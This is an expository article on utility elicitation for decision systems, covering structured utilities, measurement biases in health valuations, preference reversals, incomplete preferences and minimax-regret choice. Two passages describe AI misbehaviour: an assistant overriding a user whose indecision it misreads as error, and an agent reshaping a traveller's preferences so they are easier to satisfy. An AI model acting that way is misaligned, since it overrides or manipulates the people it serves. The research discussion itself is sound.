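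Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) doubt that comparing whole outcomes is simple enough when the outcomes have many attributes. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* cites marketing research that found people can meaningfully compare outcomes on no more than five or six attributes. Its own procedure relies mainly on local queries, which mention only a few attributes. To ask about one group of attributes, the system fixes the values of any outside attributes that share another group with an attribute in this one, and leaves out the rest.

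For arrival time and airport, the only attribute to fix is seat, because seat shares a group with arrival time. The system can tell the traveller to assume a standard seat, then ask whether she would rather land after midnight at the near airport or take a gamble between the best and worst combinations of time and airport. She does not need to think about price, stopover or baggage. Braziunas and Boutilier prove that her answer would be the same whatever their levels, as long as those levels are the same in every option. This would not hold if the seat were left unspecified, because arrival time affects how much the seat matters to her.

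### Putting the terms on a common scale

Local answers alone do not determine a utility function. One reason is that the entries in overlapping tables can change without changing the preferences the tables describe together. Suppose that, for the near airport, the table for time and airport contains 10 for landing in the evening and 5 for landing after midnight. If we subtract 5 from every evening entry, add 5 to every after-midnight entry, and make the opposite changes in the table for time and seat, every flight's total stays the same, so the two tables together still describe the same preferences. But the near-airport entries are now 5 for evening and 10 for after midnight, so a system that consulted only the time and airport table would conclude that the traveller prefers to land after midnight.

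Braziunas and Boutilier avoid this by defining each term through the utilities of complete outcomes, using a formula of Fishburn's. With the other attributes at their reference levels, the formula for the two overlapping groups is:

u(time, airport, seat) = u(time, airport, standard seat) + u(time, near airport, seat) − u(time, near airport, standard seat).

The subtraction is needed because the first two utilities both include the effect of the arrival time. For example, suppose landing after midnight is worth 0.1 at the far airport in a standard seat, 0.7 at the near airport in a flat bed, and 0.5 at the near airport in a standard seat. The system can then calculate that landing after midnight at the far airport in a flat bed is worth 0.1 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.3, without asking about that flight.

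The other reason is that each group has its own scale, from 0 for its worst combination to 1 for its best. The best seat and the lowest fare both score 1, but the traveller might take a middle seat to save $500. If the system added the local scores, it would treat going from the worst seat to the best as worth the same as going from the highest fare to the lowest. Asking more questions about seats alone, or fares alone, would not correct this.

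To find out how much each group matters, the system needs the user's utilities for two complete outcomes, one with the group at its best and one with the group at its worst, with everything else at the reference level. With m groups that makes 2m utilities, or only m if the reference outcome is also the worst possible outcome. An additive function with the same number of terms needs just as many, so overlapping groups do not increase this number. There is a shortcut for users who can express their preferences in money. If the traveller states what she would pay for each combination, her answers are already on the same scale.

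### The car-rental problem

These methods matter most for problems much larger than six flight attributes. The standard test case comes from *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006). A customer wants to rent a car, and 26 attributes may matter to her, including its size and class, the manufacturer, the rental agency, luggage capacity and safety features. Each attribute has between two and nine levels, which makes 61,917,360,000 configurations. Some of them do not exist, such as a luxury sedan with a four-cylinder engine. At five gambles per configuration and 20 seconds per gamble, eliciting a complete unstructured utility function would take about 196,000 years.

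Boutilier and colleagues divided the utility function for a car-rental problem into 36 local terms, each covering at most five attributes, with 435 utility parameters in total. They did the same for a house-buying problem, where the terms capture how features of a house depend on each other. For example, a pool needs both a large yard and a fence, and a buyer may not mind a small yard if there is a park nearby. Braziunas and Boutilier later used the car-rental problem with the attributes grouped differently, along with a small database of real apartments for rent.

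| Problem | Attributes | Possible outcomes | Local terms | Utility parameters | Time for full elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car rental (Boutilier and colleagues) | 26 | 61,917,360,000 | 36 | 435 | 12 hours |
| Car rental (Braziunas and Boutilier) | 26 | 61,917,364,224 | 13 | 378 | 10½ hours |
| House buying | 20 | 47,775,744 | 29 | 160 | 4½ hours |
| Apartments | 8 | 186 | 5 | 156 | 4⅓ hours |

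The times in the last column again assume five gambles per parameter and 20 seconds per gamble. They are slight overestimates because some parameters are set by convention, as in the flight example. The two car rental totals probably describe the same set of cars, with the first rounded.

The number of parameters is less certain. When Boutilier and colleagues report how many questions their system needed to choose a car, they describe the same model as having 150 parameters, not 435. With 150, full elicitation would take about four hours. Needing few questions is also less impressive with 150 parameters than with 435, because there is less to find out.

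Structure makes the task possible, but still unreasonably long. A company ordering a fleet might accept twelve hours of questions about gambles, but someone who needs a car for the weekend would not. Structure hardly helps with the apartments. It leaves 156 unknowns, compared with 184 if the system asked about each of the 186 apartments directly. However, the structured version's answers would still apply when new apartments came onto the market.

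### Who decides on the groups?

All these savings depend on knowing which attributes belong together. Boutilier and colleagues set the groups themselves in their test problems. Braziunas and Boutilier also take the structure as given, and say methods for eliciting it are of "primary importance" for future work.

Like the utilities, the groups can differ from user to user. Landing after midnight at the far airport is a disaster for a traveller who depends on the train, but not for one whose brother is picking her up. For the second traveller, the utilities for arrival time and airport may just add up. A designer who builds in the same groups for everybody therefore fixes part of each user's utility function in advance, and may get it wrong. Larger groups are safer because they allow for more kinds of interaction, but they require more questions.

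Bacchus and Grove think it is "probably unreasonable" to try to discover a full GAI structure by asking users about the groups directly, since the condition involves comparing lotteries over all the attributes at once. They suggest asking about two attributes at a time. The designer asks whether the user cares if the two vary together when all the other attributes stay fixed. If she does, the designer draws a line between them. Bacchus and Grove prove that the utility function is then a sum of terms, one for each set of attributes that are all joined to each other and have no other attribute joined to all of them.

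Six attributes make 15 pairs to ask about, and the 26 attributes of the car-rental problem make 325. The method can also produce larger groups than necessary. Suppose arrival time, airport and seat all interact in pairs, but the three together have no further effect. The method still puts them in one group of three, because each interacts with the other two, and the flight as a whole then has 135 unknowns. Three overlapping pairs would have been enough, with 71 unknowns. With the larger group, the traveller would spend an extra hour and three-quarters answering unnecessary questions.

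### Concepts that are not in the catalogue

Users also may not think in terms of the designer's attributes. A customer may say she wants a safe car, but the catalogue lists airbags, tyres and brakes, not safety. The designer cannot just add safety as an attribute, because people mean different things by the word. *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2010) gives the examples of a parent with young children, who thinks of airbags and child restraints, and a driver of high-performance cars, who thinks of the braking system and roll bars.

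Their solution is to learn the user's definition along with her utilities. They assume that her concept is a list of conditions on catalogue attributes, all of which a car must meet. The utility of a car is then the sum of her utilities for its ordinary attributes, plus a bonus if it fits the concept. The system could instead treat all the attributes in the definition as one group, but ten yes-or-no conditions would then need a table of 1,024 entries, even though the user has only one word and one bonus in mind.

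To learn the definition, the system can show her a car and ask whether she considers it safe. Once it has found one safe car, it changes one attribute at a time and asks again. If the car is no longer safe, that attribute is part of the definition. Ten yes-or-no attributes allow 59,049 possible definitions, but ten such questions are enough to find the right one. Finding the first safe car may take longer. If the definition has seven conditions and each is true of half the cars independently of the others, only one car in 128 will meet them all.

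Learning a customer's whole definition of safety first would often be wasteful. If her definition requires side airbags and no car in her price range has them, the rest of it makes no difference. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani therefore mix questions about the definition with questions about which of two cars she prefers. At each step the system works out how much utility she could lose, at worst, by following its recommendation, and whether more of that loss comes from uncertainty about her utilities or about her definition. It then asks about whichever contributes more.

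The two kinds of question are hard to separate. If the customer prefers one car to another, she may like its ordinary attributes better, or she may consider only that car safe. The system can either keep track of both explanations or also ask her whether she considers each car safe. In tests, asking about safety did worse because every comparison then took three questions instead of one.

The tests used randomly generated products and simulated users. With 20 yes-or-no attributes and definitions drawn from five of them, the mixed strategy halved the worst-case loss in about 12 questions and found the best product after about 30 on average. With definitions drawn from ten attributes, it took 100 questions to reduce the worst-case loss to about a sixth of its original size.

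The simulated users answered every question correctly, and their concepts always had the form the system expected. Real customers may also want a car that looks good, and catalogue attributes may not be able to define that. For concepts like that, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani instead recommend collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from those of many other users.

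## Can people give the answers, and do they have a utility function to report?

Counting gambles assumes that the traveller can answer them. She may have a definite preference but misreport it because she is tired or misjudges what a 70% chance means. She may have no preference until she hears the question, and then form one that depends on the wording. Or she may be unable to rank the two outcomes, however long she thinks. If the system accepts only "the late arrival" or "the gamble" as a reply, it cannot tell these problems apart. Asking again may correct a mistaken answer, but it cannot reveal a preference she never had.

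### One health state, several utilities

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers ask people to value states of health to compare treatments. They have never settled on one method. Froberg and Kane (1989), in *Methodology for measuring health-state preferences-I*, noted that there was no agreement on whether existing methods were scientifically adequate. Besides the standard gamble, researchers use rating scales, on which a person marks each state on a line from worst to best. In a time trade-off, the person says how many years in the best health would be worth as much to her as, say, ten years in the state being valued. Researchers may also ask how much money she would give up to be cured.

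In *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods* (Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel, 1997), the same 104 students valued 13 health states by all of these methods, in two sessions ten days apart. The table gives the average values for three of the states, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Health state | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Willingness to pay | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
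| Some problems with usual activities, no others | 96 | 93 | 87 | 73 |
| Severe pain, and some problems with mobility, usual activities and mood | 65 | 59 | 60 | 31 |
| Severe pain, severe problems with mobility, self-care and usual activities, some with mood | 34 | 28 | 46 | 11 |

The students valued the second state at 65 when they answered questions about gambles and at 31 when they marked a point on a line. Their rankings agreed much better across the four methods, with the same five mild states at the top and the same state last every time.

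Training does not seem to remove the differences between methods. Read, Quinn and Berwick (1984) questioned 67 physicians who had just attended a lecture and workshop on utility theory. Standard gambles still gave higher values than time trade-offs, which gave higher values than ratings.

Answers differ between methods partly because the methods measure different things, not only because of error. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* explains that answers to gambles partly reflect a person's attitude to risk, and answers to time trade-offs partly reflect how she values future years. A system that chooses between risky flights needs to account for the traveller's attitude to risk, so a rating scale is a poor substitute for gambles, even though it is easier to use.

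Ratings also depend on what else is on the list. Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations*, asked 172 students to rate six health states, four of which were the same for everyone. The ratings of those four depended on how many better states were on the list, which should not matter if each state has a fixed value. The researchers also tried a formula for converting ratings into gamble utilities, but its parameters varied too much to be reliable.

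Even within one method, the order of the questions affects the answers. A program can start a standard gamble at a high probability and lower it in small steps (titration), or alternate between high and low probabilities (ping-pong). Lenert, Cher and Goldstein (1998), in *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations*, randomly assigned healthy volunteers to one of two programs that differed only in this order. Both asked about life with Gaucher's disease, a rare inherited illness. Average utilities were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration. Between programs that also used different methods, average utilities for the same health state differed by as much as 0.28.

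The trial compared two groups, so it does not show how much any one person's answers would have shifted. But a shift of 0.12 could easily change a booking. If a traveller's utility for a late arrival was measured at 0.76 with titration and 0.64 with ping-pong, the system would book flight A after one interview and flight B after the other.

### Correcting for known biases

If people have stable preferences and merely misreport them, it should be possible to recover those preferences from their answers. Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2008) provide the best evidence for this in *Health Utility Bias*. They pooled 27 studies, reasoning that distortions in ratings depend on the list of items being rated and should cancel out over many studies, while distortions in gambles all push the same way. Standard gambles gave values 0.23 standard deviations higher than ratings. The gap shrank to 0.01 when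 they corrected the gambles for three known biases: people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, react to how a choice is framed, and misjudge probabilities.

This suggests that one underlying value can produce both sets of numbers. But the corrections were made to group averages, and applying them to an individual can cause problems. The usual formula for misjudged probabilities assumes that a stated chance of 0.85 feels like 0.65. For the diner who would accept a late arrival over any gamble with less than a 0.85 chance of arriving on time, the formula lowers the utility of arriving late from 0.85 to 0.65. The system should then book flight B, which is worth 0.7, but she would have chosen A if it had shown her the two flights. Whether the correction helps her depends on whether she would, on reflection, call her distrust of a 70% chance a mistake, which the formula cannot determine.

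Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, avoid the correction by asking a different question. Suppose a person finds an even chance of $160 or $10 as good as an even chance of $100 or $50. She then finds an even chance of $240 or $10 as good as an even chance of $160 or $50. In both cases the larger prize makes up for the same drop from $50 to $10, at the same odds. So going from $100 to $160 must be worth as much to her as going from $160 to $240, however she perceives an even chance. The method needs something that comes in fine gradations, such as money, so it cannot directly value being stranded overnight. Each question also builds on the previous answer, so mistakes carry over.

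### Slips and fatigue

Other errors are more like noise. Chajewska and colleagues point out that answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, where the two options are almost equally good. Engineers often model this by adding a random error to the utility of each option. In the version that Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use, the chance that a person picks the better option is

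P = Φ(d / (√2 × σ)),

where d is the gap in utility between the options, σ is the typical size of the error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the options are equally good, she picks either one half the time. If the gap is much larger than σ, she is almost always right.

Asking questions far from the point of indifference is therefore one way to get reliable answers. In a test on prenatal decisions, Chajewska and colleagues' program did this without being explicitly programmed to, because the questions most useful for the decision were usually far from that point. The last column below shows the rate of wrong answers the formula predicts at each distance if σ is 0.1.

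| Question | Average distance from indifference | Wrong answers at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.41 | 0.2% |
| Second | 0.21 | 7% |
| Third | 0.13 | 18% |

Some hard questions are unavoidable. If a traveller's true u is 0.75, the gamble that decides between the two flights is only 0.05 from her point of indifference, and she will answer it wrongly 36% of the time. But the wrong flight would lower her utility by only 0.05. A traveller with a u of 0.9 would lose 0.2 but answers wrongly only 8% of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.02 for each of them.

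A wrong answer does more harm if the system treats it as certain, as Chajewska and colleagues' program does. If the traveller with a u of 0.75 answers wrongly once at 0.7, the program permanently rules out every value above 0.7. A model that allows for noisy answers only makes those values less likely, so later answers can make them more likely again. But it assumes that errors cancel out in the long run, and the gap between titration and ping-pong did not cancel out when Lenert and colleagues repeated their questions. They found no sign in the second and third weeks that the two groups were converging.

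Fatigue probably makes slips more common, though the evidence is thin. In pilot studies, Krabbe and colleagues found that the monotony made people weary and even irritable, so they added breaks and put unrelated questionnaires between the tasks. In the 1990s, staff at the New England Medical Center needed about two hours to assess one patient's utilities, and usually left the patient in tears. Chajewska and colleagues expect shorter interviews to improve decisions by preventing mistakes caused by fatigue, but they tested their program on utility functions that other researchers had already recorded, so the test could not measure this effect. A designer cannot use this evidence to set σ late in an interview, such as at the fortieth gamble.

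### Preference reversals

Random slips should push answers in both directions. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a pattern that did not, in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered students pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

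The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet.

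The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to show that this was an artefact of careless experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed possible explanations, including weak incentives, confused students and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to rule them out. Among students who received a flat fee, 56% of choices of the safe bet led to a reversal, compared with 70% among those who played for real money. Choices of the long shot led to a reversal only about one time in eight or ten.

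In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced about two-thirds of reversals to people overpricing the long shot. People asked to name a price seem to start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds. Only about a tenth of reversals came from circular preferences.

A number with no connection to the product can have a similar effect. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the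 keyboard than for a trackball. A system that checked each student's answers for consistency would have found little wrong. The size of the effect is in dispute. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries.

### Constructed or discovered?

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for one, using whatever the question brings to mind. If people already had a value for each bet, their choices and prices would agree. But choosing draws attention to the chance of winning and pricing to the size of the prize, so the two questions produce different preferences. On this view, there may be no correct figure for an error model to recover. Lenert and colleagues came to much the same conclusion about health, writing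 that utilities are "heavily influenced by, if not created during, the process of elicitation". The idea applies most plausibly to unfamiliar and complicated choices. A regular commuter probably knows whether she likes aisle seats, but she may form some of her preferences about a holiday only as she plans it.

Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals, defended a different view in the 1990s. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have stable preferences but need practice to find out what they are. He argued that their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, but that their answers become consistent with real consequences and repeated attempts.

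Some experiments support Plott. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), James Cox and Grether had people bid for bets in repeated auctions, and by the fifth round their bids generally agreed with their choices. But practice could also produce this agreement if people copy the prices around them. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested this in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003) and found that bids drifted towards the market prices of earlier rounds. Someone discovering her own taste would have no reason to follow those prices. The clearest test is therefore whether people who start from different questions or prices end up with the same values. Lenert and colleagues' volunteers did not, but their answers had no consequences for them, so Plott could fairly object that they had no real practice.

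The discovered view is reassuring for a system that orders groceries every week, because the user will see early mistakes and can correct them. It is much less helpful for a woman deciding about prenatal testing, because she may face that choice only once.

One response is to ask users only for comparisons, never for numbers. Boutilier and colleagues allow queries that ask the user to rank outcomes, as well as gambles about single utility parameters. Choices and prices then cannot contradict each other, because the system never asks for a price, but this does not show that choices are the better guide. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one expected to leave 500 casualties a year at a cost of $55 million and the other 570 at $12 million. About two-thirds of people chose the first. Others saw the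 same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the first programme. People seem to give extra weight to the attribute they consider most important when they choose, so a system that relies on comparisons may overestimate how much its users would pay for that attribute. The students' paired comparisons of health states were not stable either, though Krabbe and colleagues had collected only 35 of the 78 possible pairs and did not consider that a fair trial.

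### Outcomes that a person cannot rank

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann called completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two lotteries, "perhaps the most questionable" of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He proved that if her preferences still satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a utility function that gives lottery x a higher expected utility than lottery y whenever she prefers x to y. But x may also have the higher expected utility when she cannot rank the two. A system given only this function could not tell which of its rankings are her preferences and which are between lotteries she cannot rank.

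A set of utility functions can represent the gaps as well. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), with a somewhat different continuity condition, that there is a set U for which

x is at least as good as y for her if and only if EU(x) ≥ EU(y) for every utility function in U.

If some functions in the set favour x and others favour y, she cannot rank them.

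Suppose a traveller is flying to her father's birthday dinner. On a scale where arriving on time is worth 1 and a night on the airport floor is worth 0, she values a late arrival at 0.6 when she thinks about missing the dinner and at 0.8 when she thinks about the night on the floor. She has no settled way of weighing the two thoughts, so she cannot rank flight A, which will arrive late, against flight B, which has a 70% chance of arriving on time and otherwise strands her overnight. But whichever thought she has in mind, she would prefer A if B's chance of arriving on time were 50%, and B if it were 90%. The system can therefore still make many bookings for her with confidence.

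Her state of mind is different from indifference. If she were indifferent, adding a $10 voucher to flight A would make her choose it. If she still cannot choose, philosophers say, the flights were never equally good to her. But she may simply be unable to detect a difference as small as $10. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a single utility function and a threshold σ, below which she cannot tell two options apart. Choosing for her is then nearly harmless, since the worse option is worse by at most σ. If she instead has several utility functions, either choice may be a serious loss according to one of them. A much larger voucher would help distinguish the two cases. It should quickly settle a choice between options she can barely tell apart, but it may not settle one in which she has strong reasons for each option.

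### When the system keeps asking

A system can also represent its uncertainty about a user as a feasible utility set, which contains every utility function consistent with the user's answers so far. Before the system asks anything, it may know only that this traveller's u is between 0.4 and 0.9. Truthful answers could narrow that to between 0.6 and 0.8, but no further, because her own preferences are imprecise within that range.

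If the system accepts only "the late arrival" or "the gamble" as an answer, it will continue even if she is unsure. Six halving questions will give it a range narrower than 0.01, say around 0.72, and it will book flight A. That figure reflects whatever was foremost in her mind when she answered, and next month she may answer the other way. A program that treats every answer as exact will then find no utility function that fits them all, and one with a noise model will attribute the inconsistency to carelessness.

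Benavoli and colleagues show that this misreading could matter for the control of AI systems. In their model, an assistant can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person refuse it. If the assistant is certain what she wants and believes that she makes mistakes, letting her decide is never the best option, because her decision can only introduce a mistake. Suppose instead that she is perfectly rational but has two utility functions, and must choose between options she cannot rank. She weights the two functions slightly differently each time, so her answers vary. The assistant interprets this variation as error, and the apparent error is largest where her two functions disagree most. An assistant that was certain of its estimate would therefore mistake her indecision for error and override her.

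Benavoli and colleagues propose two changes. The assistant should keep track of its uncertainty about the user's utilities, and the user should be able to reply that two options are incomparable. With both changes, letting a rational user decide is never a dominated choice. In one simulation, their software recovered two separate utility functions from 100 choices in which the simulated user could keep more than one option. They consider the usual training of language models, on forced choices between two responses, "flawed from the start".

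The argument is strongest against an assistant that is completely certain, and a well-designed assistant would not be. Accepting "I cannot compare these" as an answer also has drawbacks. A tired user may say it to avoid a question she could have answered, and the assistant still has to do something. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the person keeps what she has unless the proposal is clearly better, but a traveller who has to get to a dinner on Saturday and has no ticket has nothing to keep.

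An assistant can also leave a user worse off through a series of swaps. Suppose the traveller holds flight A with a $10 voucher and cannot rank flight B against flight A, with or without the voucher. An assistant that considers any swap acceptable unless she prefers what she has could exchange her booking for flight B, and then exchange flight B for flight A without the voucher. Each swap is acceptable by that rule, but together they lose her $10. The assistant can avoid this by remembering what she has given up and never moving her to something worse than that.

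### Preferences that change

A traveller who now has a complete and stable utility function, and reports it correctly, may also have a different one next year. Some changes are easy to model. Chajewska and colleagues report that women who personally know a child with Down's syndrome tend to rate having such a child as less desirable, so a system could ask about this and adjust its prior. They call it more "philosophically controversial" to represent the chance that a user's preferences will change later.

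The controversy is about which preferences should count. Brazier (2005), in *Current state of the art in preference-based measures of health*, describes how a sudden loss of health may affect people severely at first and less as they learn to live with it, and treats whether to count that adaptation as a matter of values. Suppose a patient rates life with chronic pain at 0.5 today, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), but would rate it at 0.7 after three years. An operation offers a 60% chance of full health and a 40% chance of death, so its expected utility is 0.6. She should have it according to her present utilities, but not according to her later ones. Measuring her present preferences more precisely would not resolve this. Averaging her answers over time, as a simple noise model would, gives 0.6, which makes the operation and the pain exactly equal. A system could give more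 weight to recent answers, but that assumes the latest preference is the one that counts.

The choice becomes harder when the system itself causes the change. An agent meant to satisfy its user's preferences could do so by making them easier to satisfy, for instance by showing a traveller so many late flights that she stops minding them. Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), compared eight definitions of serving a person whose preferences change in this way. Every definition either allowed influence that people would not want or made the system too cautious.

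## How can a system choose well when it knows only part of the utility function?

A system may have to book a flight for a traveller who cannot or will not say more about her utility for a late arrival, u, than that it is between 0.4 and 0.9. Often this is enough to choose well. The system can ignore outcomes that cannot happen, and it can rule out any option that is worse than another over the whole range of u. For example, it can reject a flight with a 30% chance of arriving on time and a 70% chance of stranding her, because that flight is worth 0.3 and flight A, which always arrives late, is worth at least 0.4. Even when two good options remain, finding out which is better may take more effort than the difference is worth.

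To judge that, the system needs to estimate how much worse a wrong choice could be, and a ranking cannot provide this, even when every outcome is certain. If the system has only part of a customer's ranking of cars, it may be able to determine that she could prefer another car, but not whether the difference is trivial or large. Boutilier and colleagues therefore use numerical utilities even for problems that involve no risk.

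### Regret and minimax regret

Let C be the feasible utility set, and let EU(d, u) be the expected utility of option d under the utility function u. In the flight example, the utility of a late arrival fixes the whole function, so u can stand for both. Wang and Boutilier define three quantities:

- Regret: R(d, u) = [max over d′ of EU(d′, u)] − EU(d, u)
- Maximum regret: MR(d, C) = max over u in C of R(d, u)
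- Minimax regret: MMR(C) = min over d of MR(d, C)

The regret of an option d is the utility the user loses if her true utility function is u and the system chooses d instead of the best option under u. The maximum regret of d is the most she could lose under any function in the set of possible utility functions. The minimax regret rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose flight A has utility u, which lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and flight B has utility 0.7. If the system books A, the traveller loses at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which happens when u is 0.4. If it books B, she loses at most 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which happens when u is 0.9. The rule therefore picks B. Further truthful answers can only narrow the range of u, so they cannot raise her maximum loss above 0.2.

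Here, "regret" measures only how much utility the user could lose because the system knows only part of their utility function. Some economists have instead used the word for a feeling, to explain why people depart from expected utility.

### Computing it

Since u can take any value in a range, the definition seems to require a search through infinitely many utility functions. Comparing two options at a time avoids this. If the system chooses d when d′ was available, the pairwise maximum regret is

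PMR(d, d′, C) = max over u in C of Σ [P(s | d′) − P(s | d)] × u(s).

Like expected utility, this sum is linear in the utilities. If the user's answers also give linear constraints, such as u ≤ 0.9, finding the maximum is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The maximum regret of d is the largest of its pairwise figures. Wang and Boutilier solve one program for each ordered pair of options, so 200 flights require 39,800 small programs.

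Standard gambles simplify this further, because each answer moves only one end of the range for one outcome. Since every outcome then has a separate range, the system can find the maximum without a linear program. It sets an outcome's utility to the top of its range if d′ makes that outcome more likely than d does, and to the bottom otherwise. To find the most utility the user could lose if the system chooses A instead of B, it sets u to 0.4, because B makes a late arrival less likely. To find the most the user could lose if it chooses B instead of A, it sets u to 0.9.

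This shortcut fails once the user compares outcomes directly. Suppose one flight always arrives late and another always arrives on time but without her luggage, an outcome with a utility between 0.3 and 0.8. Judging by the ranges alone, booking the late flight could leave her 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 worse off than booking the other. If she then tells the system that she would rather arrive late than lose her luggage, booking the late flight can't leave her worse off. Her answer changes neither range, since both utilities could still be as low or as high as before. Storing only ranges would therefore lose her answer, so the system has to store the inequality and solve the linear program.

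The system also needs to take care when options share some attributes. Boutilier and colleagues give an example of a product with three optional features, X, Y and Z. The customer's utility is the sum of a term for X and Y and a term for Y and Z, and the system knows a range for each value of each term. The manufacturer makes only five versions of the product.

| Features | Term for X and Y | Term for Y and Z | Total utility | Maximum regret |
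|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 9 to 17 | 0 to 10 | 9 to 27 | 7 |
| X, Y and Z | 9 to 17 | 2 to 4 | 11 to 21 | 10 |
| Y only | 10 to 11 | 0 to 10 | 10 to 21 | 11 |
| Y and Z | 10 to 11 | 2 to 4 | 12 to 15 | 15 |
| X and Z | 5 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 9 to 16 | 18 |

(Boutilier and colleagues print 15 for Y only, but their ranges give 11. The winner is the same.)

A customer who gets X and Y could lose at most 4 by not getting all three features. Subtracting the totals gives 21 − 9 = 12, which is too high because both versions include X and Y. Whatever that pair is worth to her, it adds the same amount to each version and cancels out. Only the other term differs, by at most 4 − 0 = 4. The largest possible loss from choosing X and Y is 7, compared with X and Z.

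The table also shows that minimizing regret is different from maximizing guaranteed utility. Y and Z has the highest guaranteed utility, 12, but could give the customer 15 less than X and Y would. X and Y guarantees only 9, but it is never more than 7 below the best version.

### Billions of options

With five versions, a program can compare every pair. The car-rental problem has nearly 62 billion configurations, so it has about 4 × 10²¹ pairs. Boutilier and colleagues use constraint generation, which considers only the rivals that turn out to matter:

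1. Start a list of rivals with any one product.
2. Find the product that could lose least to the rivals on the list.
3. Search all the products for the rival to which this product could lose most. If that loss is larger than the figure from step 2, add the rival to the list and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

In the small example, suppose the list starts with the version that has all three features. Step 2 picks that version, since it cannot lose anything to itself. Step 3 finds that it could lose 10 to the version with only Y, which joins the list. Step 2 then picks the version with X and Y, which could lose at most 4 to the rivals on the list, but step 3 finds that it could lose 7 to the version with X and Z. With that third rival on the list, step 2 still picks the version with X and Y, and both steps now give a maximum loss of 7, so the search ends.

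The answer is exact because the true minimax regret always lies between the two figures. Leaving rivals out can only make step 2's figure too low, and step 3's figure can't be too low because it is the full maximum regret of a product the system could recommend. If the system runs out of time, it can recommend that product and state the most the user could lose.

Each step is an integer program, in which the software looks for the best combination of attribute levels without going through the products one by one. The program's size grows with the number of utility parameters instead of the number of products. For the car-rental problem, the method needed only 63 constraints, one for each rival, and took 15 seconds on the 3-gigahertz PCs of the mid-2000s. For the smaller house-buying problem, it needed seven constraints and about half a second. In some runs, stopping early would have made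 little difference to the result. In one car-rental test that took about 25 seconds, the first ten constraints took 1.7 seconds, and the lower figure rose quickly towards its final value.

Boutilier and colleagues cannot guarantee that the list will stay short. On random problems, running time grew exponentially with the number of attributes, though the list averaged only 47 rivals at 30 attributes. They also describe an alternative with a better worst-case guarantee, but found it usually slower in practice. Narrower ranges make the computation much faster because they rule out many products, so the system tends to speed up as the user answers questions. It can also reuse the old list of rivals after each answer.

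### Averaging over a prior

Minimax regret takes no account of which values in a range are likely. A system with a prior over utilities can instead choose the option with the highest expected utility on average across the functions the user might have. If p is the prior, that average is

∫ p(u) Σ P(s | d) u(s) du = Σ P(s | d) ∫ p(u) u(s) du = Σ P(s | d) ū(s),

where ū(s) is the mean utility of outcome s. The first step holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. As Chajewska and colleagues note, the system can therefore put the mean in place of each unknown utility and use the ordinary method for a known utility function. It doesn't matter for this choice how widely the utilities vary, or whether a person who dislikes one outcome tends to dislike another.

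If every value of u from 0.4 to 0.9 is equally likely, the mean is 0.65 and the system books flight B, which is worth 0.7. There is a 40% chance that u is above 0.7 and B is the wrong flight, and in those cases the traveller loses 0.1 on average. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for flight B, compared with 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 for flight A.

In the population split evenly between 0.4 and 0.9, the mean was also 0.65, but the expected loss from booking B was 0.1. The means are enough to choose a recommendation but not to calculate its expected loss. To estimate that loss, Chajewska and colleagues' program draws many utility functions at random from the prior, finds the best strategy for each, and averages what the user would lose by following the current recommendation instead.

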